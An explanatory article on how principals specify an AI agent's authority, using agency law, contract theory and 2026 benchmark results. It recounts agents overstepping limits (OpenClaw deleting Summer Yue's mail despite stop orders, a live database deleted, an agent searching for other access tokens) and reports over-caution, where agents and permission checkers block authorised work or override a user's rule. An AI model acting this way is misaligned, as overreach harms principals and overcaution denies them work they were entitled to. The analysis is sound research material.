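# Specifying an AI agent's authority so that it matches what the principal meant

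## Grants of authority to AI agents and the gap between words and intent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for someone by using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card. People usually assign these tasks in a sentence or two of ordinary language, and the agent has to work out from those words, and any other information it has, which acts the person meant to allow. It does things nobody wanted if it reads the words too broadly, and fails to do things the person assumed it would do if it reads them too narrowly.

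In February 2026 an AI agent deleted a large number of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, after she had told it to wait for her approval. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts and chat apps, on a Mac mini. Her posts of 23 February, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, show that she told the agent to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." When it started deleting, Yue asked from her phone at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she ordered it to stop three times, the last time with "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept running, including one meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a "keep list", until she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

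Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported for Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the number at hundreds of emails. Yue has given the only explanation of the cause. She said the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she said, was so big that it triggered compaction, the step in which the software condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep working, and the condensed version no longer contained her instruction.

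Nothing was wrong with Yue's wording. When she confronted the agent, it replied "I violated it", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. But her limit existed only as text in a conversation, and the software always allowed the agent to delete. Most cases are harder, because the person never wrote the limit down at all.

### Principal, agent, harness, grant, scope

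The *principal*, a term from agency law, is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the American Law Institute's Restatement, a standard summary of US law. The Restatement describes agency as a relationship in which the principal assents to the agent acting on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees to do so.

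A *tool* is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as one that sends an email, runs a command, or charges a card. The model produces only text, so to use a tool it writes a structured request that names a function and its parameters. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines a tool call as this kind of request. The *harness*, the software around the model, then runs the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. The harness can also block a request or refer it to the user.

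Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an agent system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which the system's actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. The notation is useful because each part can change without the others. How well a model reasons, for example, doesn't determine whether it has permission to act or how broad its credentials are. Zhu and Cai exclude from U people who are affected by an action but haven't delegated any authority to the agent, such as a colleague whose meeting it reschedules.

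A *grant* is the instructions, settings, credentials and past dealings by which a principal gives an agent authority. Its *scope* is the set of acts it covers. Yue's grant consisted of her typed instruction, access to her mail account and weeks of practice on the test inbox. Its scope was reading the mail and making suggestions.

### What an agent can do, was told to do and may do

People easily confuse what an agent can do, what it was told to do and what it may do. What it can do depends on its tools, its credentials, the systems it can reach and the controls that actually work. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) calls this "effective authority". What it was told to do is the instruction. What it may do is the scope, which the paper calls the "mandate". One has to piece the scope together from instructions, work tickets, company policy and approved exceptions.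 That evidence may support an act, contradict it or leave the matter open. Salomon and colleagues would send an unresolved case to review rather than count it as a violation.

An agent that can delete the files in a workspace does not necessarily have permission to delete them. Zhang and colleagues built their test environment on this principle, leaving the forbidden action technically possible in every task. Salomon and colleagues describe the converse case, in which an alarming action was authorised. Three developers had switched off the approval prompts on their coding agents, and their machines held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted scratch tables in those databases that the developers had just made and intended to rebuild. A review found that the deletions were authorised, but nothing in the set-up could have distinguished a scratch table from a critical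 one. Salomon and colleagues work for a security firm and keep the underlying records confidential, so the episode illustrates the difference between ability and permission but does not show how common such set-ups are.

Some widely used harnesses keep almost no record of what the agent may do. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of OpenClaw and three related systems. None of the four gave the model a list of the actions the user was allowed to take, and the researchers found no check that compared a tool call with the user's permissions or with the source of the text that prompted it. OpenClaw does reserve certain tools for the owner, on the stated assumption of "one trusted operator". That restriction would not have helped Yue, because the agent deleting her mail was her own.

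### Four ways in which words miss intent

Economists usually attribute problems with delegation to conflicting interests, such as when a manager wants perks and the shareholders want profit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that these problems remain even if an AI agent has no interests of its own, because nobody can specify an objective completely. For example, an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" might close them without resolving them. The gap between words and intent takes at least four forms.

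The principal may leave a limit unstated. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user, Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request is like Yue's, but without the sentence about waiting. The agent archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotions before returning its suggestions. Emily loses nothing she wanted, but the agent has done something she did not ask for. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives a subtler case, in which the user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, is a fair way to follow that instruction. The instruction does not as clearly cover deleting the thumbnail permanently.

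In an unstated extension, the principal takes for granted something that the words do not mention. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, gives a hypothetical example in which a user wants the address of a booked hotel added to the next day's calendar entry. The agent has to open the booking confirmation to find the address, though the user never mentioned a confirmation. Under the rule in *MobileGrail*, information found along the way may fill in a missing detail but cannot authorise a further operation. If the confirmation contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the agent should not follow it.

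That rule works well against planted instructions. It is less helpful in ordinary tasks, where the principal has seldom named every operation the job needs and the limits of "filling in a detail" are unclear. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the principal asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent sent the dates along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator and the AI model that scored the runs agreed on what had been sent, but the annotator judged the additions to be outside the authorisation, while the model treated them as context.

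An instruction can also leave the target unclear. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent, describes a user who asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of unclear targets by replacing exact names with phrases such as "the old one" and keeping the rest of the task fixed. Among runs in which the agent acted, it hit a wrong object 9.6% of the time when the instruction named a unique target and 75.1% of the time when the reference was vaguest. Vagueness about the action itself did less damage. The models were small or are now dated, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

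Finally, circumstances may arise that the principal did not foresee. Yue had not pictured an inbox large enough to push her instruction out of the agent's working record. In another incident that Anthropic describes, an agent ran into a login error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The user had said nothing about borrowing credentials, presumably because the login was supposed to work. Zhang and colleagues list less obvious cases, such as an old instruction that stays in memory after it has stopped being relevant, or documentation for an interface that has since changed. More careful drafting can only partly solve this problem, since a principal cannot list circumstances that have not occurred to them.

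A single request can go wrong in several of these ways. When a user asked Anthropic's agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in a code repository), it deleted branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, a limit the request didn't state, and "old" left it unclear which branches to delete. These problems need different remedies. Pochampally separates asking for a fact ("Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?") from asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"), and an answer to one question does not answer the other.

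### Overreach and over-caution

*Overreach* is an act outside the scope, whether or not it does harm. Anthropic calls a common form of it "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but does more than the user would approve. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overreached in 19.2% of runs.

*Over-caution* is refusing, or asking about, an act that the grant already covers. It can do as much harm as overreach. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a user who sends an agent to secure a rental flat, with permission to pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and to pass on the required documents. The user forfeits the deposit if the application does not go through. The process breaks down during the dealings with the letting agency, and the software logs the event and halts everything. The safeguards have held, but the user may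 lose both the flat and the deposit.

Researchers have measured this failure less often. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), studies almost always omit the rate of false denials. Two recent benchmarks do test for it. *AgentBoundary* (2026) includes tasks in which an action looks risky but the agent has the permission it needs, and in 56 of the 106 scenarios in *SteerBench-Work* (2026) the right answer is to go ahead. Pochampally summarises the two as showing that models often refuse authorised actions that look risky, and that when they judge a proposed action, they wrongly hold back authorised work far more often than they wrongly allow unsafe work.

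Reducing either error, overreach or blocking wanted acts, tends to increase the other because wanted and unwanted acts often look alike beforehand. The model or harness that screens them has to decide how much evidence of approval to require. Requiring more prevents more overreach but also blocks more of what the principal wanted.

Anthropic's figures show the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing overeager ones. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, a second AI model checks the coding agent's actions in the user's place. The checker's first stage, which Anthropic told to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a stage of careful reasoning cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The sample included only 52 overeager actions,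 and Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Models show a loose version of the same trade-off between acting too readily and holding back too often. Pochampally compared ten models with human annotators. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 19.4% of those where most would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%. But GPT-OSS-20B made both errors more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash, so part of the difference between models is in the quality of their judgement.

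Better information can also help models distinguish authorised from unauthorised requests without a trade-off. Siu and colleagues wrote pairs of scenarios with the same request, authorised in one and unauthorised in the other. Without information to distinguish the two, ten models handled both correctly in 5.8% of pairs. When the harness supplied a list of the user's permissions and labelled each document with who had written it, the figure rose to 49%. The models carried out fewer unauthorised requests and failed no more of the authorised ones, although they still failed about 37% of those. Blocking every unauthorised call would have raised the score only to 63%, because a harness cannot carry out authorised requests that the model declines to attempt.

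### An invented example: four people to Lisbon

Suppose the head of a small team tells her agent, "Book flights and a hotel for the four of us for the Lisbon conference, and keep it under €4,000." The agent can use her email and calendar, a folder with the team's passport scans, and a company card with a limit well above €4,000. It finds flights for €2,080 and a hotel for €1,800, a total of €3,880. Checked bags cost another €140, which brings the total to €4,020.

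Whether the agent may pay for the bags depends partly on what "it" means. If "it" means the cost of the whole trip, the bags put that cost €20 over the limit. If "it" means only the flights and the hotel, the bags don't break the limit, but the sentence doesn't mention them, so authority to buy them has to come from what people normally need on such a trip.

The fares are non-refundable. Buying them might make sense on a tight budget, but a manager who knows that the conference could be postponed might forbid it. The hotel asks for passport data before arrival. Sending the data could count as completing a detail of the booking or as an unapproved disclosure, and three of the passports belong to people other than the principal. The outbound flight also clashes with a meeting in her calendar. The agent could move the meeting, but she did not ask it to, and other people are due to attend.

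The agent can do all of these things, but the instruction doesn't mention any of them. Asking about each would be safe in one sense, but it would interrupt her four times, and the fare might rise before she replies.

Agency law, which courts developed for human agents, includes tests for what an instruction covers beyond its words and rules for who is bound when agents exceed their authority. Capability security, a branch of computer security, can limit a program to the access its task requires, which makes many acts outside its authority impossible.

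## Express terms: stating the scope in words

Express authority is authority that a principal has stated in words. In the Lisbon example, it covers flights, a hotel and a figure of €4,000, but most of the awkward questions are about things the principal didn't state. The obvious remedy is to state more, in a *scope statement*, which is a sentence or record that specifies which acts a task permits and on which objects. It can be a line added to a request, an entry in a settings file or a signed electronic document.

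### The parts of a scope statement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a model of access control in which a system needs four facts to decide on a request: who is asking, what action they want to take, on which object, and in what environment. Ji and colleagues built their tests of vague instructions on this model. The user's own agent always made the request, so the instruction had to supply the action, object and environment. A principal who hands over a whole task also needs to set limits on amount and time, state the purpose, and list the decisions they are keeping.

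The permitted acts are the verbs of the statement. Loose verbs cause trouble, as "clean up" did in the previous section's examples.

A principal can identify the objects by name or by a condition. Names leave less room for error, but the principal has to know them in advance. A condition also covers objects the principal has never seen. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses conditions. One of its statements lets a coding agent delete artifacts (files that builds and experiments leave behind) only if they are in the development environment, belong to a user called alex and are part of a component called auth.

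The environment is the system or account in which the agent's action takes effect. A command that is harmless in a test system can be disastrous in a live one. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. An agent was reportedly working on a task for the staging system, a rehearsal copy of the live one, when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. The instruction had not limited the agent to staging.

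Limits on amount usually concern money, but a principal can also cap the number of messages sent or files changed. A time limit ends the authority on a set date, so the agent cannot rely on an old instruction still in its memory.

The purpose helps the agent choose between permitted acts and notice when the task no longer serves that purpose, but it doesn't permit any act by itself. The decisions the principal keeps are those the agent must ask about, however sure it is of the answer.

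### The Lisbon instruction rewritten

With all of these parts, the team head's instruction might read:

- Acts: Book return flights and a hotel for the four of us, with one checked bag each, and pay for them.
- Objects: The travellers are the four people on the conference registration. The hotel must be within walking distance of the venue.
- Environment: Use my work mailbox and the company card. You may read my calendar but not change it.
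- Limits: Everything together, with bags, taxes and fees, must cost no more than €4,000. Finish by Friday at 6 pm.
- Purpose: All four of us should be there from the opening session to the closing one.
- Decisions I keep: Ask me before you buy anything non-refundable or send anyone's passport data.

This version is about six times as long as the original and answers every question the original raised. The bags are part of the job, but they count towards the €4,000, so the agent may not buy the combination that comes to €4,020. It has to ask about the non-refundable fares and the passports. It can tell her that the outbound flight clashes with a meeting but cannot move the meeting.

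These terms raise new doubts. Two of them conflict, because the four bags she wants would take the cost over the limit. The agent could look for a cheaper hotel, leave out one bag or ask her, but the statement doesn't rank these options. Some words are also vague. It is unclear whether a fare is "non-refundable" if the airline refunds it only as a voucher or after deducting a fee. The hotel may collect a tourist tax at the desk, weeks after Friday. If the airline cancels the flight on Saturday, the agent's authority to rebook will already have lapsed.

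Her wording cannot give the agent authority over three of the passports, because they belong to her colleagues and she can only pass on authority that she has.

### Experiments with and without a stated scope

Yang and colleagues measured how a scope statement affects the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each can use a *permission checker*, a second AI model like the one in Claude Code's auto mode.

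Each agent ran 128 development and operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old branches, and 244 cases from a benchmark of planted instructions. An answer key for each operations task lists the objects the agent may change, and an action that names any other object is out of scope. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, all in response to harmless requests. The checkers approved 54% of these in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked authorised actions, at rates so close to those for out-of-scope actions that the difference could be due to chance. Claude Code's checker, for instance, blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones.

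Most of these mistakes came from missing information. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale artifacts from a range of tickets but did not say whose. The agent proposed deleting another user's artifacts, and the checker allowed it. When the researchers added the ownership restriction to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

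They then sent the recorded actions back to the checkers without executing them, changing one thing at a time. Stronger checker models did not help. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex's checker wrongly approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code's approved 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's errors fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests for a careful second look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

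More facts about the target did not help overall either. When the researchers ran a common checking procedure with nine models, it approved 58% of out-of-scope actions at first and 59% after they added tool outputs and details such as each object's owner. Identifying a file's owner doesn't help a checker that has no indication that ownership matters.

Adding one scope statement to each request made a large difference:

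| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model running the agent | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
| Model checking permission | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen 3.7 Max |
| Out-of-scope actions | 24 | 84 | 35 |
| Wrongly approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Wrongly approved, with scope statement | 8% | 20–26% (two runs) | 20% |
| Wrongly blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
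| Wrongly blocked, with scope statement | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Tasks ending in the correct state, original request | 25% | 34% | 21% |
| Tasks ending in the correct state, with scope statement | 94% | 99% | 49% |

According to the paper's abstract, wrongful approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26% for the 132 actions that broke unstated rules, but the percentages are based on counts for all 143. Wrongful blocks also fell, although the drop for Codex could be due to chance. If the checkers had only become stricter, they would have blocked more of the authorised actions, so the statements must have helped them tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

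The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions when they repeated the 128 operations tasks with the statements added, for a total of 384 runs. With the original requests, Claude Code had made out-of-scope changes in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. Qwen Code still left many tasks unfinished, partly because it kept trying to write to a memory file and was denied.

These figures show the best case. Yang and colleagues took the statements from the answer key they used to mark the actions, so the statements contained every rule that mattered, but nobody writing a request has such a key. The researchers did not test partial or mistaken statements, and their benchmark's deliberately ambiguous requests make the starting error rates high. They also cite a less encouraging result from *Intent Contracts*, another November 2026 paper. Its experiments clarified only the terms for the environment,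 and agents still hit wrong targets in 40–49% of the runs that changed anything.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing a statement of scope. It used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that only one request contained a "Scope of consent" block. Claude Code running on the model GLM-4.6 overreached in 0.0% of scenarios with the block and 17.1% without it. Removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models predate the paper, which appeared in May 2026, and Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5.

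Qu and colleagues took this as a warning about benchmarks, because an agent that is told its limits in the prompt no longer has to infer them. It is good news for a principal, but the effect was smaller in their main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the request, the files and the temptations. In that set, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios when the prompt did not state its limits and 11.8% when it did, a difference well within chance. The researchers treat the larger effect, from the 76 scenarios, as an upper bound because they picked those scenarios by hand.

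A stated limit can also fail outright. In one of their runs, the request spelled out what was out of scope, but the agent OpenHands, also running GLM-4.6, still deleted a file marked "do not delete" and a database script the company needed for compliance. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and how closely the statements matched the rule at stake, so it is hard to tell why the statements worked so much better in Yang and colleagues' study.

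A principal who can word only one part of an instruction carefully should choose the object. Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 on 69 tasks, each worded in 32 ways. Among runs in which the agent acted, wrong-object errors were almost eight times as common with the vaguest references to the object as with exact names (see the previous section). Vagueness about the action raised the share of runs with wrong-object errors only from 31.9% to 50.4%.

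The agents were hardly more careful when a mistake could do more damage. When they acted, they hit a wrong object in 37.3% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and in 37.6% of runs where it would spread through a shared or live system. They also acted at nearly the same rate in both cases, 65.5% and 64.0%. A principal who wants an agent to take more care with a live system should therefore say so in writing.

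Even when an instruction named the target exactly, the agent went beyond the authorised scope in 31.4% of the runs in which it acted on the instruction, for example by using a broader command than the job needed. This happened most in tasks involving traffic routing, capacity or alerts, where the settings are shared and a change made for one service affects others.

### Why no statement covers every case

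In economics, an agreement that specifies what follows from every action in every circumstance is a *complete contract*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that designers of AI systems cannot write one, for the same reasons that the parties to ordinary contracts cannot. They had in mind the reward function, the score that a designer uses to train a system. Applied to a grant of authority, the argument runs as follows:

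1. A statement matches the principal's intent in every case only if it gives the right answer for every act in every circumstance that may arise.
2. Principals cannot think of every circumstance.
3. Even for circumstances they could think of, working out and writing down the right answer takes effort, and at some point the effort costs more than it saves.
4. Some terms cost too much to enforce, because they call for a lot of evidence or because long agreements produce more disputes and errors.
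5. Some circumstances are impossible to describe without ambiguity, or the person enforcing the term has no way to verify them.
6. Statements of scope are therefore routinely incomplete.

An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, even though the parties probably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

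AI weakens the premise about effort, because a model can draft fifty terms for the Lisbon trip in seconds. A later section covers systems that do this. But the principal still has to read the terms, and terms she has only skimmed are poor evidence of what she meant.

The premise about verification holds up well for AI agents, and Yang and colleagues' data include a clear example. A command to cancel a computing job contains only the job's number. A checker that sees the command but not the output of earlier queries cannot tell whose job it is, so it cannot apply a rule about ownership. In the common checking procedure, the checker approved 55% of out-of-scope cancellations under the original requests and 60% with the rule stated. The share fell to 4% only when the checker had both the rule and the tool outputs.

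The 384 clean reruns limit the conclusion, because they show that a complete statement is possible for some work. Eight statements were enough for all 128 tasks because the tasks were of four routine kinds and the objects had a recorded owner, component and environment. Much office work is like this. The argument is stronger for a task like the Lisbon trip, where the agent deals with airlines, hotels and other people's calendars.

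A principal could also add a term forbidding the agent from doing anything the statement leaves out. This would determine whether any act is allowed, including acts the principal didn't foresee, but the result would often be wrong. For example, the agent could not reply when the hotel wrote to ask about arrival times. In unforeseen cases, the agent would mostly be too cautious instead of overreaching, which may be preferable where mistakes do serious harm.

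The extra term does not cover side effects of the acts that the statement allows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. The robot is allowed to carry boxes, but it knocks over a vase that someone later puts in its path, because its reward counts only boxes. A human worker whose contract also did not mention vases would walk around the one in her path, because she would take the contract to include a term against breaking things.

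The example also shows why adding another general rule is unlikely to solve the problem. "Disturb as little as possible" would protect the vase, but it would be the wrong rule if the boxes held medical equipment for trauma patients and the vase blocked the only quick route. It might be the right rule again if the patients held the vase sacred. People settle such questions by drawing on law, custom and what they know of the principal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to do the same.

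### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A *rule* fixes in advance what is allowed, as in "no fare above €550 per person". A *standard*, such as "a reasonable fare", leaves the judgement to whoever applies it when the case comes up.

Rules take effort to write but are easy to apply, and anyone can check whether the agent followed them. But they can give the wrong result in cases the writer did not foresee. The €550 rule forbids a €552 fare that includes a bag, even though it costs less than a €520 fare plus €35 for a bag. A standard would allow it. However, the agent must use judgement each time it applies a standard, and the standard works only as well as the agent's idea of "reasonable" matches the principal's.

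Sometimes it makes sense to leave a term open even when the parties could fill it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe two such cases from the economics of contracts. The parties may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or expect a third party with better information, such as a court, to complete the term later. For an AI agent, the instruction "ask me before you buy anything non-refundable" is a small planned renegotiation, and a permission checker can act as the third party.

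Precise terms can also draw effort away from imprecise ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an older result in economics that paying teachers by their pupils' test scores can make them neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, if a scope statement sets the price to the euro and mentions nothing else, the agent might book a 5 am departure with two changes. The purpose line guards against this to some extent, since four exhausted travellers would get little out of an opening session.

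Problems arise when a statement mixes rules with standards without settling which has priority. Codex's checker rates each action for how well the user authorised it and for how much harm it could do. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with scope statements, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of the 16 approvals, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. The user's rule excluded these actions, but the checker overrode it with its own standard.

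A rule suits acts that the principal can describe exactly and where a mistake would be serious, such as payments above a limit or deletions in a live system. Choices that depend on taste or on details nobody knows yet, such as which hotel to book, are better left to a standard. The principal can specify that the rule takes precedence when both apply.

### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns scope statements for purchases into signed records that software can check. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance announced the donation on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The alliance reports that its payments working group,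 chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is now developing specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which has two kinds of record. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. Both can be "open", containing only the user's conditions, or "closed", referring to one finished order. A user who is present approves the closed mandates.

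If the user wants the agent to buy something later, on its own, the agent first states what it thinks it should purchase. The user confirms this, for example with a fingerprint, on a screen that no language model controls, and the software behind the screen signs the open mandates. Once the agent finds a suitable order, it signs closed mandates that refer back to the open ones. The merchant then checks the order against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the card credentials checks the payment against them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires both checks to run in ordinary deterministic code. AP2 treats every language model, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker.

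The conditions correspond to several parts of a scope statement. The user can specify the objects by listing acceptable products and their quantities, merchants, and payment cards. The user can limit amounts by setting a range for a single payment and a total budget for repeated ones. The user can also restrict how often the agent pays and between which dates, and AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

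AP2 accepts only rules. Anyone may define a new type of condition, but they must supply the procedure for evaluating it. In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. A rule can easily express the price limit, but no condition in version 0.2 expresses nearness to a stage, so the agent would have to turn that wish into a list of acceptable tickets. A merchant who is unsure whether an order meets the user's needs can require the user to return and confirm it.

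Formal terms can be ambiguous too. The documentation defines the limits on a single payment as whole numbers of cents, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of "100.50".

The protocol does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants. A language model still translates the user's words into conditions, and the user has to catch its mistakes on the confirmation screen. After the user confirms them, the conditions are fixed, and the agent cannot get the merchant's software to interpret them more loosely.

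For the Lisbon trip, the team head would probably need two pairs of mandates, because AP2's product condition does not allow one open Checkout Mandate to cover several orders. She might allow €2,200 for the flights and €1,800 for the hotel. With four bags the flights would cost €2,220, so the payment would fail even if the bags were a sensible purchase. If she had listed only the seats, the merchant would have to reject an order with bags whatever the price, because the order must match the list exactly.

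Signed mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence, after a transaction, of what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that fraud systems, dispute resolution and regulators need this information. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let the parties to a card payment look up what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

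All of this concerns purchases. Version 0.2 has no condition for sending a passport scan to a hotel or for moving a meeting, so for such acts the agent can rely only on the principal's words and what they imply.

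## Implied authority: what an instruction covers beyond its words

In agency law, *actual authority* is the authority a principal has given an agent. It includes express authority, which the principal put into words, and *implied authority*, which the agent may reasonably infer. Both bind the principal equally. Rasmusen (2004) gives the example of a department store's general manager who hires clerks. The contracts bind the store even if nobody told the manager that hiring was part of the job. Apparent authority, by contrast, depends on what the principal led an outsider to believe.

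### The test in the Restatement

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed to it that the principal wants it to do so (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). Under section 2.02, quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), the agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives".

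The belief has to come from the principal's *manifestations*, the words and conduct by which the principal conveys a wish. An unexpressed wish doesn't count. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment in the Restatement that agents may also have to interpret the situation the principal has placed them in. For an AI agent, that includes its settings, credentials and past tasks, but access alone is weak evidence of authority. In the Lisbon example, the limit on the team head's company card is clearly not her travel budget.

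The words "necessary or incidental" cover the ordinary steps of a job. In an example from Open Casebook, a free law textbook, someone asked to repair a car's brakes doesn't need permission to use a particular socket wrench, but plainly may not open a laboratory to develop new brakes. An act can be incidental without being indispensable. An auctioneer could pass every bid to the owner of the goods, but auctioneers normally accept bids themselves, so the authority to sell includes accepting bids.

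Section 2.02 also defines a reasonable understanding. If the agent knows that the principal gives a word a particular meaning, that meaning applies, even if it is unusual. Otherwise the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the circumstances it has notice of and its duty of loyalty. An agent can therefore be wrong about what the principal wanted and still have authority, so the principal bears the risk of giving an instruction that a reasonable person would misread.

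An agent's authority depends on the circumstances when it decides how to act. If the fare to Lisbon falls the day after the agent buys the tickets, the purchase was still authorised. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, an earlier instruction stops giving authority once circumstances have changed so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains this in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) by describing the agent as an extension of the principal. The agent must therefore read instructions in light of the principal's present wishes.

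OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait when it condensed the conversation, and it then deleted mail of hers. Under the Restatement, people have notice of a fact once someone has properly notified them of it, so a human assistant who forgot her instruction would still have had no authority to delete her mail. If we hold the software to the same standard, its deletions were unauthorised too, even though the instruction was no longer available to the model.

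The test can narrow an instruction as well as widen it. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), an earlier edition, describes a photographer who authorises a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. One cheque has a term printed on the back that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher. The manager's instructions literally cover endorsing this cheque. But she understands that her job is to bank money, not to make other agreements for the photographer, so she has no actual authority to release the claims.

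### Instructions with gaps and instructions with two meanings

In *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan*, a 1990 decision of the Kentucky Court of Appeals, a church had regularly hired Bill Hogan to paint its building and had let him bring his brother Sam as an assistant, according to Quimbee's account of the case. In 1986 a church elder hired him again, and neither man mentioned a helper. The church had decided that any helper should be Gary Petty but did not tell Hogan, according to Wiki Law School's account. When Hogan reached a part he couldn't paint alone, he and the elder discussed Petty, but the elder never said that Hogan had to hire him. Hogan hired Sam, who fell and broke his arm after half an hour.

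The court held that Hogan had implied authority to hire Sam, which made Sam an employee of the church for workers' compensation. It relied on the past practice and on the job's need for a second person. The church had also paid for Sam's half hour, which happened too late to influence Hogan's understanding but was evidence of what the church had been willing to accept. The preference for Petty made no difference, because the church never gave it to Hogan as an instruction. In Counsel Stack's *Estell v. Barrickman*, an earlier Kentucky case, the court had described implied authority as actual authority "circumstantially proven".

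A limit that the principal does communicate has the opposite effect. In a Tennessee case, a building owner told a contractor not to charge any materials for the project. The contractor charged materials anyway, and the trial judge made the owner pay the supplier, partly because the materials had gone into the building. The Court of Appeals reversed the judgment, holding that the contractor had no implied authority to buy on credit in the owner's name, even though the owner had benefited from the purchases.

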